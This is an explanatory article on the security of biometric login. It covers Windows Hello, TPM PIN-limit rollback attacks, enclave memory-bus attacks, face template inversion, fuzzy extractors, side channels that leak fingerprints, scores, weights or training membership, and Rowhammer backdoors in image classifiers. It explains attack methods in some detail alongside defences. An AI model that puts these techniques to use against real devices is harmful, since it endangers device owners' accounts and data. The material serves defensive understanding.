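BSI published ERNW's full report of about 170 pages in July 2026. According to Insinuator's summary, it covers the path from the login screen to Kerberos, including the format of the template database. SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026) says the researchers examined face recognition on Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021, so some internal details may differ in current versions of Windows 11. ERNW's report confirms that the TPM can protect the authentication key but does not fully protect the biometric data and the processes around it.

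The conclusion that attracted most attention, reported in *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* (Belfiore, 2026), was that a long PIN can be safer than biometrics without ESS. Fame Systems' *Cybersecurity & Protection* explains that this applies only when the attacker has administrator rights on the computer and the TPM limits guesses at the PIN. BSI still considers Windows Hello for Business effective against phishing and stolen passwords.

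A PIN is a secret that comes from outside the machine, and the TPM checks it before allowing the key to be used. An administrator who doesn't know the PIN has to guess, and the TPM limits guesses. Windows Hello requires a PIN even from people who normally use their face, so enabling face login adds a second way to reach the same key. Face login gives the TPM no such secret to check, so without ESS an administrator can get in that way by editing a file.

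The advantage shrinks if the victim keeps using the compromised computer. Software with full control of Windows may record the PIN as the victim types it, and Mollema's technique works without a PIN once a session is open. A long PIN helps most when the victim does not use the computer again, for example after a thief takes the laptop or after a single use of a shared computer.

BSI also recommends that only one person enrol on each device. This limits whom a local administrator can impersonate, though it doesn't protect that person from a planted template.

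Microsoft has since announced, in *Expand passwordless access with confidence* (November 2026), that Windows users will sign in with their PIN after a restart and be able to use face or fingerprint for later unlocks. Apple's phones have long worked this way, and their passcode also supplies a secret that the phone needs to decrypt its files. Windows could similarly protect the templates with a key derived from the PIN and kept in isolated memory until the next restart. Microsoft describes the change mainly as an improvement in consistency, but says it will build on this pattern as it strengthens the security of Windows Hello.

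### Why the TPM cannot guard the templates

After the attacks became public, Biometric Update mentioned storing the templates in the TPM as a possible fix. Oßwald and David concluded that this would bring no significant benefit. A TPM has little permanent memory, and the amount varies by manufacturer. Windows could instead keep the templates on the disk and encrypt them with a key held in the TPM. But the biometric service would still need to read them without supplying any secret, and an administrator could do the same.

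A TPM can tie a key to the state of the computer and release it only if the expected version of Windows has started. That would stop a thief who starts a different operating system, but not an administrator, who works inside the expected version of Windows and leaves its startup files unchanged.

The TPM can check a PIN because comparing a short secret takes very little computing power. To check a face in the same way, it would have to run the matcher, which needs far more computing power than the chip has. The alternative is to run the matcher somewhere that has enough power but that the administrator cannot access.

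### What isolation separates

ESS creates an isolated area of memory with a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. According to Microsoft, only isolated processes can access this area. The infrared camera writes its frames directly into it, and the matcher runs there. Windows still stores the templates on disk, but it encrypts them with keys that exist only inside the isolated area. After a match, the isolated processes authorize the key through their own secure connection to the TPM.

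This addresses both weaknesses. An administrator can still reach the template file but has no key to edit it, and the permission to sign no longer passes through ordinary Windows. However, the face is still not a secret. The TPM still acts on a yes-or-no answer and relies on the hypervisor to protect that answer from tampering.

For fingerprints, ESS requires a sensor that does the matching on its chip and uses a factory-installed certificate to prove its identity to the isolated part of Windows. Face login requires an infrared camera with ESS support in its firmware, a supported chipset, and a table in the computer's own firmware that lists the protected camera hardware. Every ESS computer also needs TPM 2.0 and support for the hypervisor that isolates this part of Windows.

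Many computers lack some of this. According to Biometric Update, Oßwald told The Register that PCs without Intel chips may not have a secure camera sensor. This is no longer generally true, because Microsoft enables ESS on all Copilot+ PCs (its category of computers for running AI models locally), including those with AMD and Qualcomm processors. But some Copilot+ PCs have no built-in sensor that supports ESS.

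External cameras do not work with ESS, so a desktop user with a separate webcam has to choose between face login and isolation. External fingerprint readers gained support in August 2026. Windows Central's *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security?* (2026) plausibly suggests that the two differ because a reader can finish the match inside certified hardware and send only the result, whereas a camera has to send its pictures safely to a matcher elsewhere. When a user upgrades to ESS, Windows deletes the existing biometric enrolments and their credentials, which is inconvenient but sensible because someone could have altered the old templates. On a shared computer, the weakest Windows Hello setup determines the security level for everyone.

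Phones use hardware to isolate secure code from ordinary code. With Arm TrustZone, the technology behind the isolated environment in most Android phones, the processor switches between an ordinary mode and a secure one. Every memory access is marked with the mode it came from, and the hardware blocks ordinary accesses to secure memory. A small second operating system runs in the secure mode, with programs for matching and for managing keys. Apple's Secure Enclave goes further by running this work on its own processor core, so a bug in how the main processor shares its time between programs is less likely to expose the Enclave.

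| System | What enforces the boundary | What both sides share | What the login still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello without ESS | Ordinary Windows permissions | Almost everything | Every administrator and driver |
| Windows Hello with ESS | The hypervisor | Processor and memory chips | The hypervisor, the firmware and the isolated processes |
| Arm TrustZone | A mode of the main processor | Processor cores and memory chips | The secure operating system and its programs |
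| Apple Secure Enclave | A separate processor core | Memory chips and, on newer models, the neural engine | The Enclave's firmware |
| Server enclaves | Access checks in the processor and encrypted memory | Processor cores and memory chips | The processor maker, and anyone who can open the server |

None of these boundaries stops a convincing fake in front of the genuine camera, such as Red Bleed's infrared video.

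### Bugs inside the boundary

Isolation keeps ordinary software out, but it doesn't fix bugs in the isolated software. In 2022, Alon Shakevsky, Eyal Ronen and Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University examined the key-management program that runs inside TrustZone on Samsung's Galaxy phones. The program encrypted keys before handing them to Android for storage, but it let Android influence a number that this kind of encryption must never reuse. An attacker who controlled Android could make the number repeat and recover keys that were supposed to stay in the secure hardware. The flaw affected flagship models from the S8 to the S21, and Samsung released patches. Every phone's secure system contains code of this kind, so such bugs are a more realistic concern for phone owners than an attack on the memory chips.

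The TPM itself can also be flawed. Insinuator lists a 2017 vulnerability that made certain TPM chips generate weak keys. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without having to defeat the matcher or the isolation around it.

### Resetting the TPM's count of wrong PINs

A short PIN is acceptable because the TPM limits the number of guesses. In November 2026, researchers at Technische Universität Berlin showed how to remove this limit on PCs whose TPM is firmware inside the main processor, as is now common (Werling, Prein and colleagues, *Hello Again*, 2026). An attacker can tap the connection between a separate TPM chip and the processor, a weakness that firmware TPMs avoid. But a firmware TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it stores its data, including the number of failed PIN attempts, on a flash chip on the mainboard.

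The processor encrypts these data and checks that nobody has changed them, but neither step shows whether they are current. An attacker can't read or edit the data but can copy them, make several guesses and then put the old copy back.

Newer flash chips counter this with a number that can only go up. Suppose that the stored data carry the number *i* and the chip's counter stands at *n*. At startup, the processor asks the chip for a signed copy of *n* and accepts the data only if

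i = n

Each failed PIN increases both. An old copy then has too low a number, and the processor rejects it.

The team defeated this protection in two ways. AMD's processors sent the flash chip a command to increase its counter but never checked whether the counter had increased. A small circuit board between the processor and the chip blocked the command and returned a false confirmation, which worked because the chip does not sign that reply. Intel's processors did check, but flash chips from Winbond, a leading manufacturer, leaked the key that signs the counter when the researchers briefly disturbed the chips' supply voltage. The Intel laptop set up the same signing key at every start, so one leak was enough to forge the counter from then on.

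Two AMD desktops had no such flash chip, and both accepted an old copy without any further trick. The Intel computers that lacked the chip rejected an old copy, apparently because Intel has a separate protection.

Windows Hello allows five attempts before it requires a restart. The researchers restored the old data at each restart, which let them try about four PINs a minute on an HP laptop. On a Framework laptop, they attacked BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, in the mode that requires a PIN before Windows starts. This mode has no attempt limit beyond the TPM's 32, so the attack ran about eight times faster. The table shows the longest time an attacker would need; a random PIN would take half as long on average.

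| Length of numeric PIN | TPM limit intact, one guess every 10 minutes | Windows Hello, limit bypassed | BitLocker, limit bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

The five-hour figure applies only if an administrator has lowered BitLocker's usual six-digit minimum for PINs. Several of the tested laptops allowed only one guess every two hours after a lockout. At that rate, guessing a four-digit PIN would take up to 833 days if the limit were intact.

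The researchers ran both demonstrations on real, locked and encrypted laptops, but in each they tried only 236 PINs, starting close to the right one. They projected the longer times from the measured speed. An attacker also needs the laptop, the skill to open it and fit a circuit board between the mainboard and the flash chip, and days or weeks of undisturbed time.

The HP laptop was a Copilot+ PC, the category on which Microsoft enables ESS by default. ESS isolates the biometric path, but an attacker who guesses the PIN does not need to pass face recognition.

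The result also affects BSI's advice, which relies on a long PIN together with the TPM's limit on guesses. BSI had in mind an administrator, who can copy the encrypted key object that Windows sends to the TPM. Werling and colleagues expect that someone with this object could bypass the five-attempt limit in Windows and guess at about BitLocker's speed, though they did not test this. A six-digit PIN would then take at most about 20 days to guess. A PIN of six random characters, each a lower-case letter or digit, would take up to about 120 years, so adding letters helps far more than adding a digit or two.

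AMD can fix its part with firmware that reads the counter back after each increase, but Winbond's flaw requires a change to the chip. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared, but 凤凰网's *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年* (2026), a Chinese news report from a few days later, says that AMD had issued a security advisory. Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack moderate and said it would raise the recommended minimum PIN length to six digits. The researchers would prefer a permanent lockout after 32 failures. A legitimate user who has failed 32 times is unlikely to get the PIN right on the next try, and can reset it online.

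### Tapping the memory of a server

Some companies run their matcher on another company's cloud servers. Intel and AMD sell processors that can isolate a program on such servers. The processor encrypts the program's memory and stops the server's operating system from reading it. It can also sign a statement identifying the program that is running. A bank could check this statement before sending the program the key that decrypts the bank's template database.

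Two attacks published in 2025 broke this protection with hardware placed between the processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM, by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a circuit board that cost about $50 to build. The board behaves normally while the server starts and passes its checks, then redirects some of the processor's memory accesses to a different location once the attacker switches it on. This gave the researchers access to protected memory on Intel servers and let them defeat AMD's check of which program had started. The board works with DDR4 memory, an older generation that many servers still use.

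TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The equipment records the encrypted data as it travels to the memory modules. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

Both attacks exploit a compromise that the processor makers adopted for speed. The encryption depends only on the key *k*, the memory address *a* and the data *m*:

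C = E(k, a, m)

The same data written to the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. TEE.fail used these repetitions to work out the secret keys with which processors sign their statements. The formula also includes nothing that changes over time, so the processor decrypts an old value without detecting that it is old. Werling and colleagues exploited the same weakness on the flash chip.

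Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on memory from the threats these products are meant to stop, so the data centre's employees and suppliers remain a risk for a cloud matcher. As with phone attestation, a stolen signing key adds to the risk, because an attacker could extract the key from their own server and use it to sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine elsewhere. A bank that trusted the signature alone would send its template key to that machine. The bank can reduce this risk by also requiring proof that the machine belongs to the cloud provider.

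These attacks matter much less for phones. A phone's main memory usually sits in the same package as the processor or very close to it, which makes the connection hard to tap. Apple's newer Secure Enclaves also include a fresh number in the encryption of each memory block and check that no old block has been put back. The risk to laptops falls in between. The hypervisor behind ESS controls what software and devices can access, but not the electrical lines to the memory chips. A laptop thief will still usually find a short PIN easier to attack.

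### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

If isolation fails, or if a service never had any, an attacker may obtain the templates. An embedding is a list of numbers that contains enough information to rebuild a usable picture of the face, a technique called template inversion or model inversion. An attacker collects public pictures of faces, runs them through the matcher's network and trains a second network to turn the resulting embeddings back into pictures. The attacker then gives the second network a stolen embedding.

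*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) notes that earlier work reports success rates above 90% for inverting unprotected embeddings from standard face networks. Success generally means that the matcher accepts the rebuilt face. The same face wouldn't necessarily unlock a phone, because a depth camera and PAD check for things that a rebuilt picture lacks. A web service that accepts an uploaded selfie is a much easier target.

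The repeated queries that Rahimi and colleagues used can recover a template from a matcher's answers alone, so an attacker does not always need to steal the database. Copying the database, however, gives an attacker everyone's templates at once.

Encrypting the database helps only if the attacker does not also get the key. Prabhakar and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker takes everything that the system stores permanently. Websites prepare for the same case by storing a hash of each password, the output of a one-way function, and applying the function again to the password entered at each login. This does not work directly for faces, because captures of the same face vary and even the smallest change to the input produces a completely different hash.

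### Deriving the key from the face

A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that produces the same key from slightly different samples. Many designs use a set of evenly spaced reference points, called codewords. At enrolment, the system picks a random codeword *c*, then stores a helper value *p* and a hash *r*:

p = x − c

r = H(c)

It discards the embedding *x* and the codeword. At login, the system subtracts the helper from the new embedding *x′*, which gives

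x′ − p = c + (x′ − x)

If the new embedding is close enough to the old one, the nearest codeword to this result is *c*, and its hash equals *r*. The system can also derive an encryption key from *c*.

Suppose the embedding were a single number and the codewords were the multiples of 10. At enrolment the face gives 43.2 and the system picks 70, so the helper is the difference, −26.8. At the next login the face gives 41.9. Subtracting the helper yields 68.7, and the nearest codeword is again 70. If a stranger's face gives 55, the subtraction yields 81.8, which rounds to 80 and produces the wrong hash.

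Deriving the key from the biometric would close the gap behind Face Swap. If Windows encrypted each user's protector data with a key from that user's face, swapping the account identifiers would fail, because the administrator's face would produce the administrator's key. A planted template would fail for the same reason. Oßwald and David call this the only real solution to the missing secret, but say it would require a massive overhaul of the system. Isolation would still be necessary, since an administrator could capture the key from memory the next time the victim logged in.

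The helper value is the weak point. In the example, a thief who knows that the helper is −26.8 knows that the face gives a number ending in 3.2, such as 33.2, 43.2 or 53.2. If real faces only gave numbers between 30 and 50, two candidates would remain, and the thief could use the stored hash to find the right one. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, but embeddings of real faces cluster together, so the helper can reveal much more about a real face than about random numbers.

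Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using existing fuzzy extractors that measure ordinary distance between embeddings, as modern face networks require. Most earlier designs suit iris codes and similar data, which use a different kind of distance. They trained a network called PIPE to rebuild faces from the stored hash and helper, and it succeeded against the existing designs more than 60% of the time. Older inversion attacks succeeded as little as 0.8% of the time in some cases, so a designer who tested only against those could have concluded that the protection worked.

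The team then proposed a new design, Snapper-FE, which resisted all the inversion attacks they tried and was still fast and accurate enough for face login. They also proved its security under stated assumptions about how unpredictable face embeddings are. The proof covers any method of attack, including those the team hadn't tried, but only if the assumptions hold. The experiments used face networks in a laboratory, not a commercial login system.

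A fuzzy extractor also cannot prevent guessing on its own, because it must tolerate some variation in the owner's face and so accepts a small share of strangers. A thief with the stored hash and helper can try faces on another computer until one reproduces the key, just as with a stolen template and model. For an even chance of success, the thief needs about 35,000 faces at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 50,000, or 693,000 at 1 in a million, regardless of the key's length.

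Designers can make each guess slower, as they do with password hashes. If one attempt takes a second on the thief's computer, 35,000 attempts take almost ten hours and 693,000 take eight days. A thief with a hundred computers would need less than two hours even for the longer search. The same calculation would also delay every genuine login.

A stronger option is to combine the key from the face with a random key *K* that never leaves a security chip:

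final key = H(c, K)

Someone who steals only the database then cannot test guesses, because every guess also requires *K*. An administrator who edits the templates gains nothing, because the victim's face is still part of the calculation. An attacker who has the whole device can still submit guesses to its chip, so the chip must count them and keep the count after a restart.

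## What timing, power and radio emissions reveal

Isolation stops other software from reading the matcher's memory, but someone can still measure the physical effects of running it. A program's running time can depend on its data. So can a chip's power use, because its circuits draw current mainly when they switch between 0 and 1. These changing currents also produce electromagnetic waves, and a cable can act as an antenna.

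A common model of the power *P* that a processor draws while it handles a value *v* is

P = a × HW(v) + b + noise

where HW(v), the Hamming weight, is the number of ones in the binary form of *v*, and *a* and *b* are constants of the device. The noise usually hides the effect of a single bit, so an attacker repeats the measurement and takes the average. A hundred repetitions reduce the noise to a tenth.

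Some of these leaks help an attacker log in, while others harm only privacy.

| What leaks | Example | Value to someone trying to log in |
|---|---|---|
| The biometric | A fingerprint rebuilt from a sensor's emissions | High, if the attacker can make a working copy or inject the image |
| The match score | A comparison that takes longer for better guesses | High, if the system allows enough attempts |
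| The model's weights | Weights calculated from power measurements | Indirect, because a copied model lets the attacker practise |
| Training data or other stored facts about a person | Delays in a processor's matrix unit | None by itself |

### Fingerprints, irises and palms from sensor emissions

The fingerprint sensor under many phones' displays emits a weak electromagnetic field while it scans a finger. In *Recovering Fingerprints from In-Display Fingerprint Sensors via Electromagnetic Side Channel*, Ni, Zhang and Zhao (2023) recorded this field using the charging coil of a modified wireless power bank as an antenna. When the owner pressed the sensor, the power bank interrupted charging for three to five seconds and recorded the signal. One neural network turned the recording into a rough fingerprint image, and another removed noise. The researchers then 3D-printed the ridges on a thin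 piece of resin for about five cents. The whole process took three to five minutes.

The tests covered four phones with optical sensors and one, the Samsung Galaxy S10, with an ultrasonic sensor. The copies unlocked the phone on the first attempt in 12 of 50 trials, and within three attempts in 27. All five phones allowed four attempts before requiring the passcode.

However, the enrolled fingers in those trials were also 3D-printed, from a public collection of low-resolution prints. When the researchers enrolled five real fingers on each phone, only 3 of 25 trials succeeded, all on the OnePlus 10 Pro and the Huawei P30 Pro. The copies had a resolution of 64 dots per inch, while the phones' sensors scan at 300 to 550. The real-finger result better indicates the risk to phone owners, though better training data might raise that risk.

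The attacker also has to get very close and know the phone model in advance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between recovered and original prints fell from 0.75 with the coil 2 mm away to 0.45 at 10 mm. The team collected separate training data for each phone model and each coil. The noise-removing network sometimes introduced errors, and in one failed trial it turned an arch, one of the basic ridge patterns, into a loop.

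Later attacks listen to the connection that carries a camera's pictures to the processor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EMIRIS*, did this with the infrared cameras used for iris recognition. Such a camera sends its pixels one after another, row by row, so the arrival time of a signal identifies the pixel. If each row has *W* pixels, and ignoring the short gaps between rows, pixel number *k* belongs at

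row = ⌊k / W⌋, column = k mod W

With 640 pixels per row, pixel 1,300 is in row 2, column 20, counting from zero. The strength of the signal gives the pixel's brightness. In the researchers' test, bright areas produced weaker emissions than dark ones.

Palm readers are harder to eavesdrop on because many alternate between a visible-light picture of the skin and an infrared picture of the veins. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two streams in *EMPalm*. They also combined several radio frequencies, because different shades of grey can look identical at any single frequency.

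| Biometric | Devices | Measure of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, enrolled with printed pieces (Ni and colleagues) | Five phones | The phone unlocked within three attempts | 54% |
| Fingerprint, enrolled with real fingers (Ni and colleagues) | The same five phones | The phone unlocked within three attempts | 12% |
| Iris (Li and colleagues) | Infrared iris sensors | A recognition model accepted the rebuilt image | 53.5% |
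| Palm (Xu and colleagues) | Seven prototypes and three commercial readers | A recognition model matched the image to the victim among 100 people | 65.3% |

An attacker would still have to inject a rebuilt iris or palm image behind the sensor, or make a physical copy that passes the liveness check, so the figures don't show how often an attacker could open a door or pay at a till. But collecting the image may be easier than with the power bank, because both papers describe an antenna hidden nearby, for example behind a wall.

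A message authentication code stops an attacker from replacing the picture on the cable, but not from eavesdropping on the cable. Encrypting the picture inside the sensor would make the signals on the cable look random, but the sensor's own circuits would still need shielding because they handle the picture before encryption. Ni and colleagues also suggest emitting an interfering signal during the scan.

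Switching to a passcode does not entirely remove the problem. Researchers had already inferred passcodes from phone emissions, and *Capacitive Touchscreens at Risk* (2026) describes another electromagnetic attack on phone touchscreens.

### Comparisons that leak the score

A matcher that measures distance adds up the squared differences between two embeddings and accepts if the total is within a limit. A programmer might save time by stopping the sum as soon as it exceeds the limit. A poor guess then fails after fewer additions than a nearly correct one, so the running time reveals how close the guess was.

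Suppose a template consists of only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the system accepts a squared distance of 1 or less. An attacker who can see the distance, but not the template, might proceed as follows:

| Guess | Squared distance | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | Increase the first number |
| (1, 0) | 20 | Closer, so continue |
| (2, 0) | 17 | Closer, so continue |
| (3, 0) | 16 | Closer, so continue |
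| (4, 0) | 17 | Further away, so return to 3 and increase the second number |
| (3, 1) | 9 | Closer, so continue |
| (3, 2) | 4 | Closer, so continue |
| (3, 3) | 1 | Accepted |

The system rejects the first seven guesses, so its answers alone would not tell the attacker which way to go. If the leaked distances are exact, the attacker can skip the search. Let D(0) be the squared distance for a guess of all zeros, and Dᵢ the squared distance after changing the *i*th number to 1. The *i*th number of the template is then

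tᵢ = (D(0) − Dᵢ + 1) / 2

In the example, D(0) is 25 and D₁ is 20, which gives t₁ = 3. Reconstructing an embedding of 512 numbers would take 513 attempts, compared with more than 10,000 for Rahimi and colleagues' original method, which used yes-or-no answers.

Running times are much less exact. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and the squared differences are spread evenly over 512 numbers. For a guess at a squared distance of 2.0, the running total exceeds the limit after about 256 numbers. For a guess at 1.5, it does so after about 341. If the processor handles one number per clock cycle, the better guess takes about 85 cycles longer, or about 30 nanoseconds at 3 GHz.

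Software on the same machine may be able to detect such a difference, but network delays make it hard to measure remotely. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, measured a standard deviation σ of about 30,000 cycles in response times over a single network hop. For a time difference δ to stand out by two standard errors, an attacker needs about

n = 8σ² / δ²

measurements of each guess, which here comes to about a million. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an attack on a product.

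The program can fix this flaw by always adding up all 512 squared differences before comparing the total with the limit. The extra work is negligible compared with running the face network. Allowing only five attempts also stops the search, so the flaw matters most on servers and terminals that don't cap attempts.

### GATEBLEED

Recent Intel server processors contain a circuit for multiplying matrices, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Kalyanapu and colleagues found that AMX powers down in stages when idle, so it takes longer to wake the longer it has been unused. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when AMX is fully powered, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles at the four lower stages. The longest delay is about ten millionths of a second.

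The delay leaks information when a model does different amounts of work for different inputs. An early-exit network, for example, stops partway through if it is confident of its answer. Networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so those examples more often cause an early exit and leave AMX idle.

The attacker runs a program on the same processor core as the model, submits an input to the model, and times a multiplication of their own. A long delay suggests that the model exited early, and therefore that the input was probably in its training data. This is called membership inference. The attacker needs neither administrator rights nor the model's answer. Developers sometimes add idle instructions to the shorter path so that both paths take the same time, but these instructions don't use AMX, so they don't hide the difference.

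The researchers tested the attack on one processor, the Xeon Gold 5420+. The next two generations of Intel's Xeon server processors also have AMX, but phones do not. On a transformer with 24 layers, the attack distinguished training examples from other inputs with 81% accuracy. It correctly identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others as training examples.

On a six-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the attack distinguished early exits from full runs 99.72% of the time. The paper's abstract and a later article by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, also titled *GATEBLEED*, give the other widely quoted figure, 99%, as the accuracy of membership inference on this classifier, but in the results tables of both, 99.72% appears only as the accuracy of detecting early exits. An early exit does not prove membership, because a network can also be confident about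 a digit that was not in its training data.

Even an attack with 81% accuracy can be wrong about most of the people it flags when few of those tested are in the training data. If one person in a hundred is in the data, then at the transformer's error rates the attack would correctly flag 0.78% of all the people tested and wrongly flag 15.84%, so fewer than 5% of those flagged would be in the data.

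Neither article tested a face model. An ordinary face network runs all its layers for every picture, so it would leak this way only if its designers added early exits or a choice between smaller networks. The attack might then help someone learn whether a company had trained its model on their photos. It would not normally show who had enrolled, because enrolment does not retrain the network. An exception would be a website that trains its recognition system on its users' photos, like the one Cole and colleagues simulated.

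Membership inference does not let an attacker log in, because it yields no face, template or key. A server that runs the matcher only after the liveness check passes could leak something more useful to an attacker. How long AMX has been idle might reveal which check rejected a fake, and so what the attacker needs to improve. Running both checks every time would prevent this.

Another version of GATEBLEED can read a server's memory remotely using Spectre, which makes a processor briefly run instructions on data the attacker isn't allowed to read. A secret bit determines whether those instructions wake AMX, and the server's next response time reveals the bit. The researchers read 8-bit secrets over a busy network at about one bit every 15 seconds. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take 32 minutes, and an unencrypted template of 512 32-bit numbers would take almost three days. The attack works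 only if the server's code already contains a suitable sequence of instructions and can reach the secret in memory.

| Fix | Measured cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully powered | Up to 12% more power | None of the measured attacks |
| Keep AMX powered down between uses | 35% longer running time | None of the measured attacks |
| Reset AMX whenever the processor switches programs | Under 2% more power and time at fewer than 10 switches a second; 11.6% more power and 30% more time near 1,000 | Reading memory remotely |
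| Lenovo's firmware update of June 2024 | Not reported | Membership inference from the same core |

Kalyanapu and colleagues recommend the reset as the most practical fix. Isolating the model is not enough, because the delays were also visible when AMX ran inside SGX, Intel's technology for isolating programs on a server.

The power use of small devices without AMX can reveal whether an example was in a model's training set. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, tested this on two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in many appliances. At best, their attack ranked a random training example above a random one from outside the training set about 91% of the time, without seeing the model's output. The attacker needs physical access to the device, an identical device to practise on and data similar to the training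 set. Models that were already vulnerable to ordinary membership inference also leaked more through their power use, so training a model to memorize less should reduce both leaks.

### Personal data in a server's response time

Some services look up extra information about a person before running their model. *FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) showed that the response time can reveal this information to someone who only sends ordinary requests over the internet.

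Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, and accelerators save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The number of zeros, and therefore the running time, varies with the information about a person that the network processes. An attacker can exploit this leak by measuring response times for people whose information they already know, then training a classifier to infer the same information about others from their response times.

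In hospital records, the attack identified which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone. Its accuracy was 61% on Intel processors, with or without AMX, and 70% on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. On medical images, with eleven possible answers, its accuracy was only 25%.

A bank's login might similarly look up recent transactions or fraud warnings before deciding whether to trust an attempt. Anyone who could submit attempts in a customer's name might then learn something about that customer. This would do little to help an attacker log in, because the face network's running time depends on the submitted picture, which the attacker already has, and the template is used only in the short comparison afterwards.

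Asher and colleagues propose delaying every response until the longest possible running time has passed, which reduced performance by 7.24% on average. Disabling zero-skipping would double the running time and use up to 25% more energy per operation. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences.

### Reading a model's weights from its power use

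An attacker who can measure a device's power use may be able to calculate its model's weights. Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5. If the input is 1, the product is 3 or 5, which in binary is 11 or 101. Both contain two ones, so the power use is about the same. If the input is 3, the product is 9 or 15, which in binary is 1001 or 1111. The second contains twice as many ones, so the processor should draw more power if the weight is 5.

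In practice, the attacker sends many known inputs *xᵢ*, records a power trace *Tᵢ* for each, and scores every candidate weight *w* by how well it explains the traces:

L(w) = Σ log p(Tᵢ | HW(w × xᵢ))

The attacker chooses the candidate value with the highest score. A 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the attack in *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) searches in stages. It uses only the leading bits to find promising ranges, then compares the exact values within them. The attack recovered one weight exactly with 99% success from 171 traces and 100% success from 263.

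The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. The researchers first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board, a ChipWhisperer-Lite, which is made for this kind of measurement. Its Arm Cortex-M4 processor ran at only 7.37 MHz, and the program signalled the start of each calculation. The network had just 67 weights, and the attack targeted the first, whose input the attacker chooses directly.

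A face network has millions of weights. An attacker can use one set of traces to recover many of them, because every run uses the whole network. But the inputs to later layers depend on the earlier weights, so mistakes could accumulate. A phone's accelerator also performs many multiplications at once, which mixes their signals. The experiment does not show that anyone can copy a phone's face matcher this way, only that storing a weight at full precision does not protect it. Even a complete copy, like a model copied out of an app, would not unlock anything by itself.

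### Random skipping, added noise and masking

One proposed defence, MACPruning, randomly skips some of the multiplications in the first layer, which makes the measurements harder to align. It skips only pixels that contribute little to the answer, so the model stays accurate. In theory, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially.

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues broke this defence in *Double Strike* (January 2026). The program has to check whether each pixel is important and whether to skip it, and the different outcomes produce power patterns of different length and shape. They used these patterns to find the important multiplications in each trace, cut out the rest, and ran an ordinary weight-recovery attack. They targeted the first eight weights of each neuron in the input layer and recovered 96% of the important ones.

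This experiment also used a ChipWhisperer-Lite and a simple network. The original program was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version from its published description. They argue that rewriting the program without such checks would not make the defence secure, because the important pixels would still appear in every trace.

Adding noise to the power supply is a simpler defence, but it only increases the number of power traces an attacker needs. Ten times as much noise requires about a hundred times as many traces, so Fillo and colleagues' 171 traces would become about 17,000. Someone who owns the device can collect that many, because the weights do not change.

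Masking offers stronger protection by splitting each secret number into random parts. For every run, the device picks a new random number *r* and replaces the weight *w* with *w − r* and *r*. It multiplies the input *x* by each part and uses the fact that

x(w − r) + xr = xw

The device performs this arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed size, as the hours do on a clock. Each part on its own is then completely random, so the power use at any one moment reveals nothing about *w*. An attacker has to combine measurements from two moments, which is much harder when the measurements are noisy.

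Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, because the device multiplies each part of a split value separately. Other operations add more work because they can't be applied part by part. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 2 unchanged, but if 2 is split into 5 and −3, applying the rule to each part gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. The device instead needs a longer calculation that uses fresh random numbers and never combines the parts. Even if masking only doubled the running time, a face network that takes 0.6 seconds would take 1.2, more than the one second that Android recommends for unlocking.

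Masking the comparison with the template takes far less computation than masking the whole network. Splitting a template of 512 numbers into two parts requires only 512 extra multiplications and a more complicated step, the check against the threshold. For a login, masking the comparison is therefore a better use of limited computing power, because it protects the template, while masking the network mainly protects the manufacturer's model.

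## Memory faults that change the model while it runs

A program that shares a memory chip with a login system may be able to change the system's model as well as observe it. In a Rowhammer attack, the program rapidly and repeatedly accesses certain rows of the chip until bits in neighbouring rows change. Researchers have used this to plant backdoors in running image classifiers. These experiments did not target authentication products.

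### How hammering flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the computer has to refresh it, typically every 64 milliseconds. To read data, the chip opens the whole row that contains it. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that opening a row repeatedly makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. Each opening takes roughly 50 billionths of a second, so more than a million fit between two refreshes. If a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips.

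Access permissions don't stop the attack because the attacker's program reads only its own memory, in the rows next to the victim's. Since DDR4, memory chips have detected rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshed their neighbours early. Attack tools such as Blacksmith also open decoy rows, so the chip fails to detect the rows next to the victim's.

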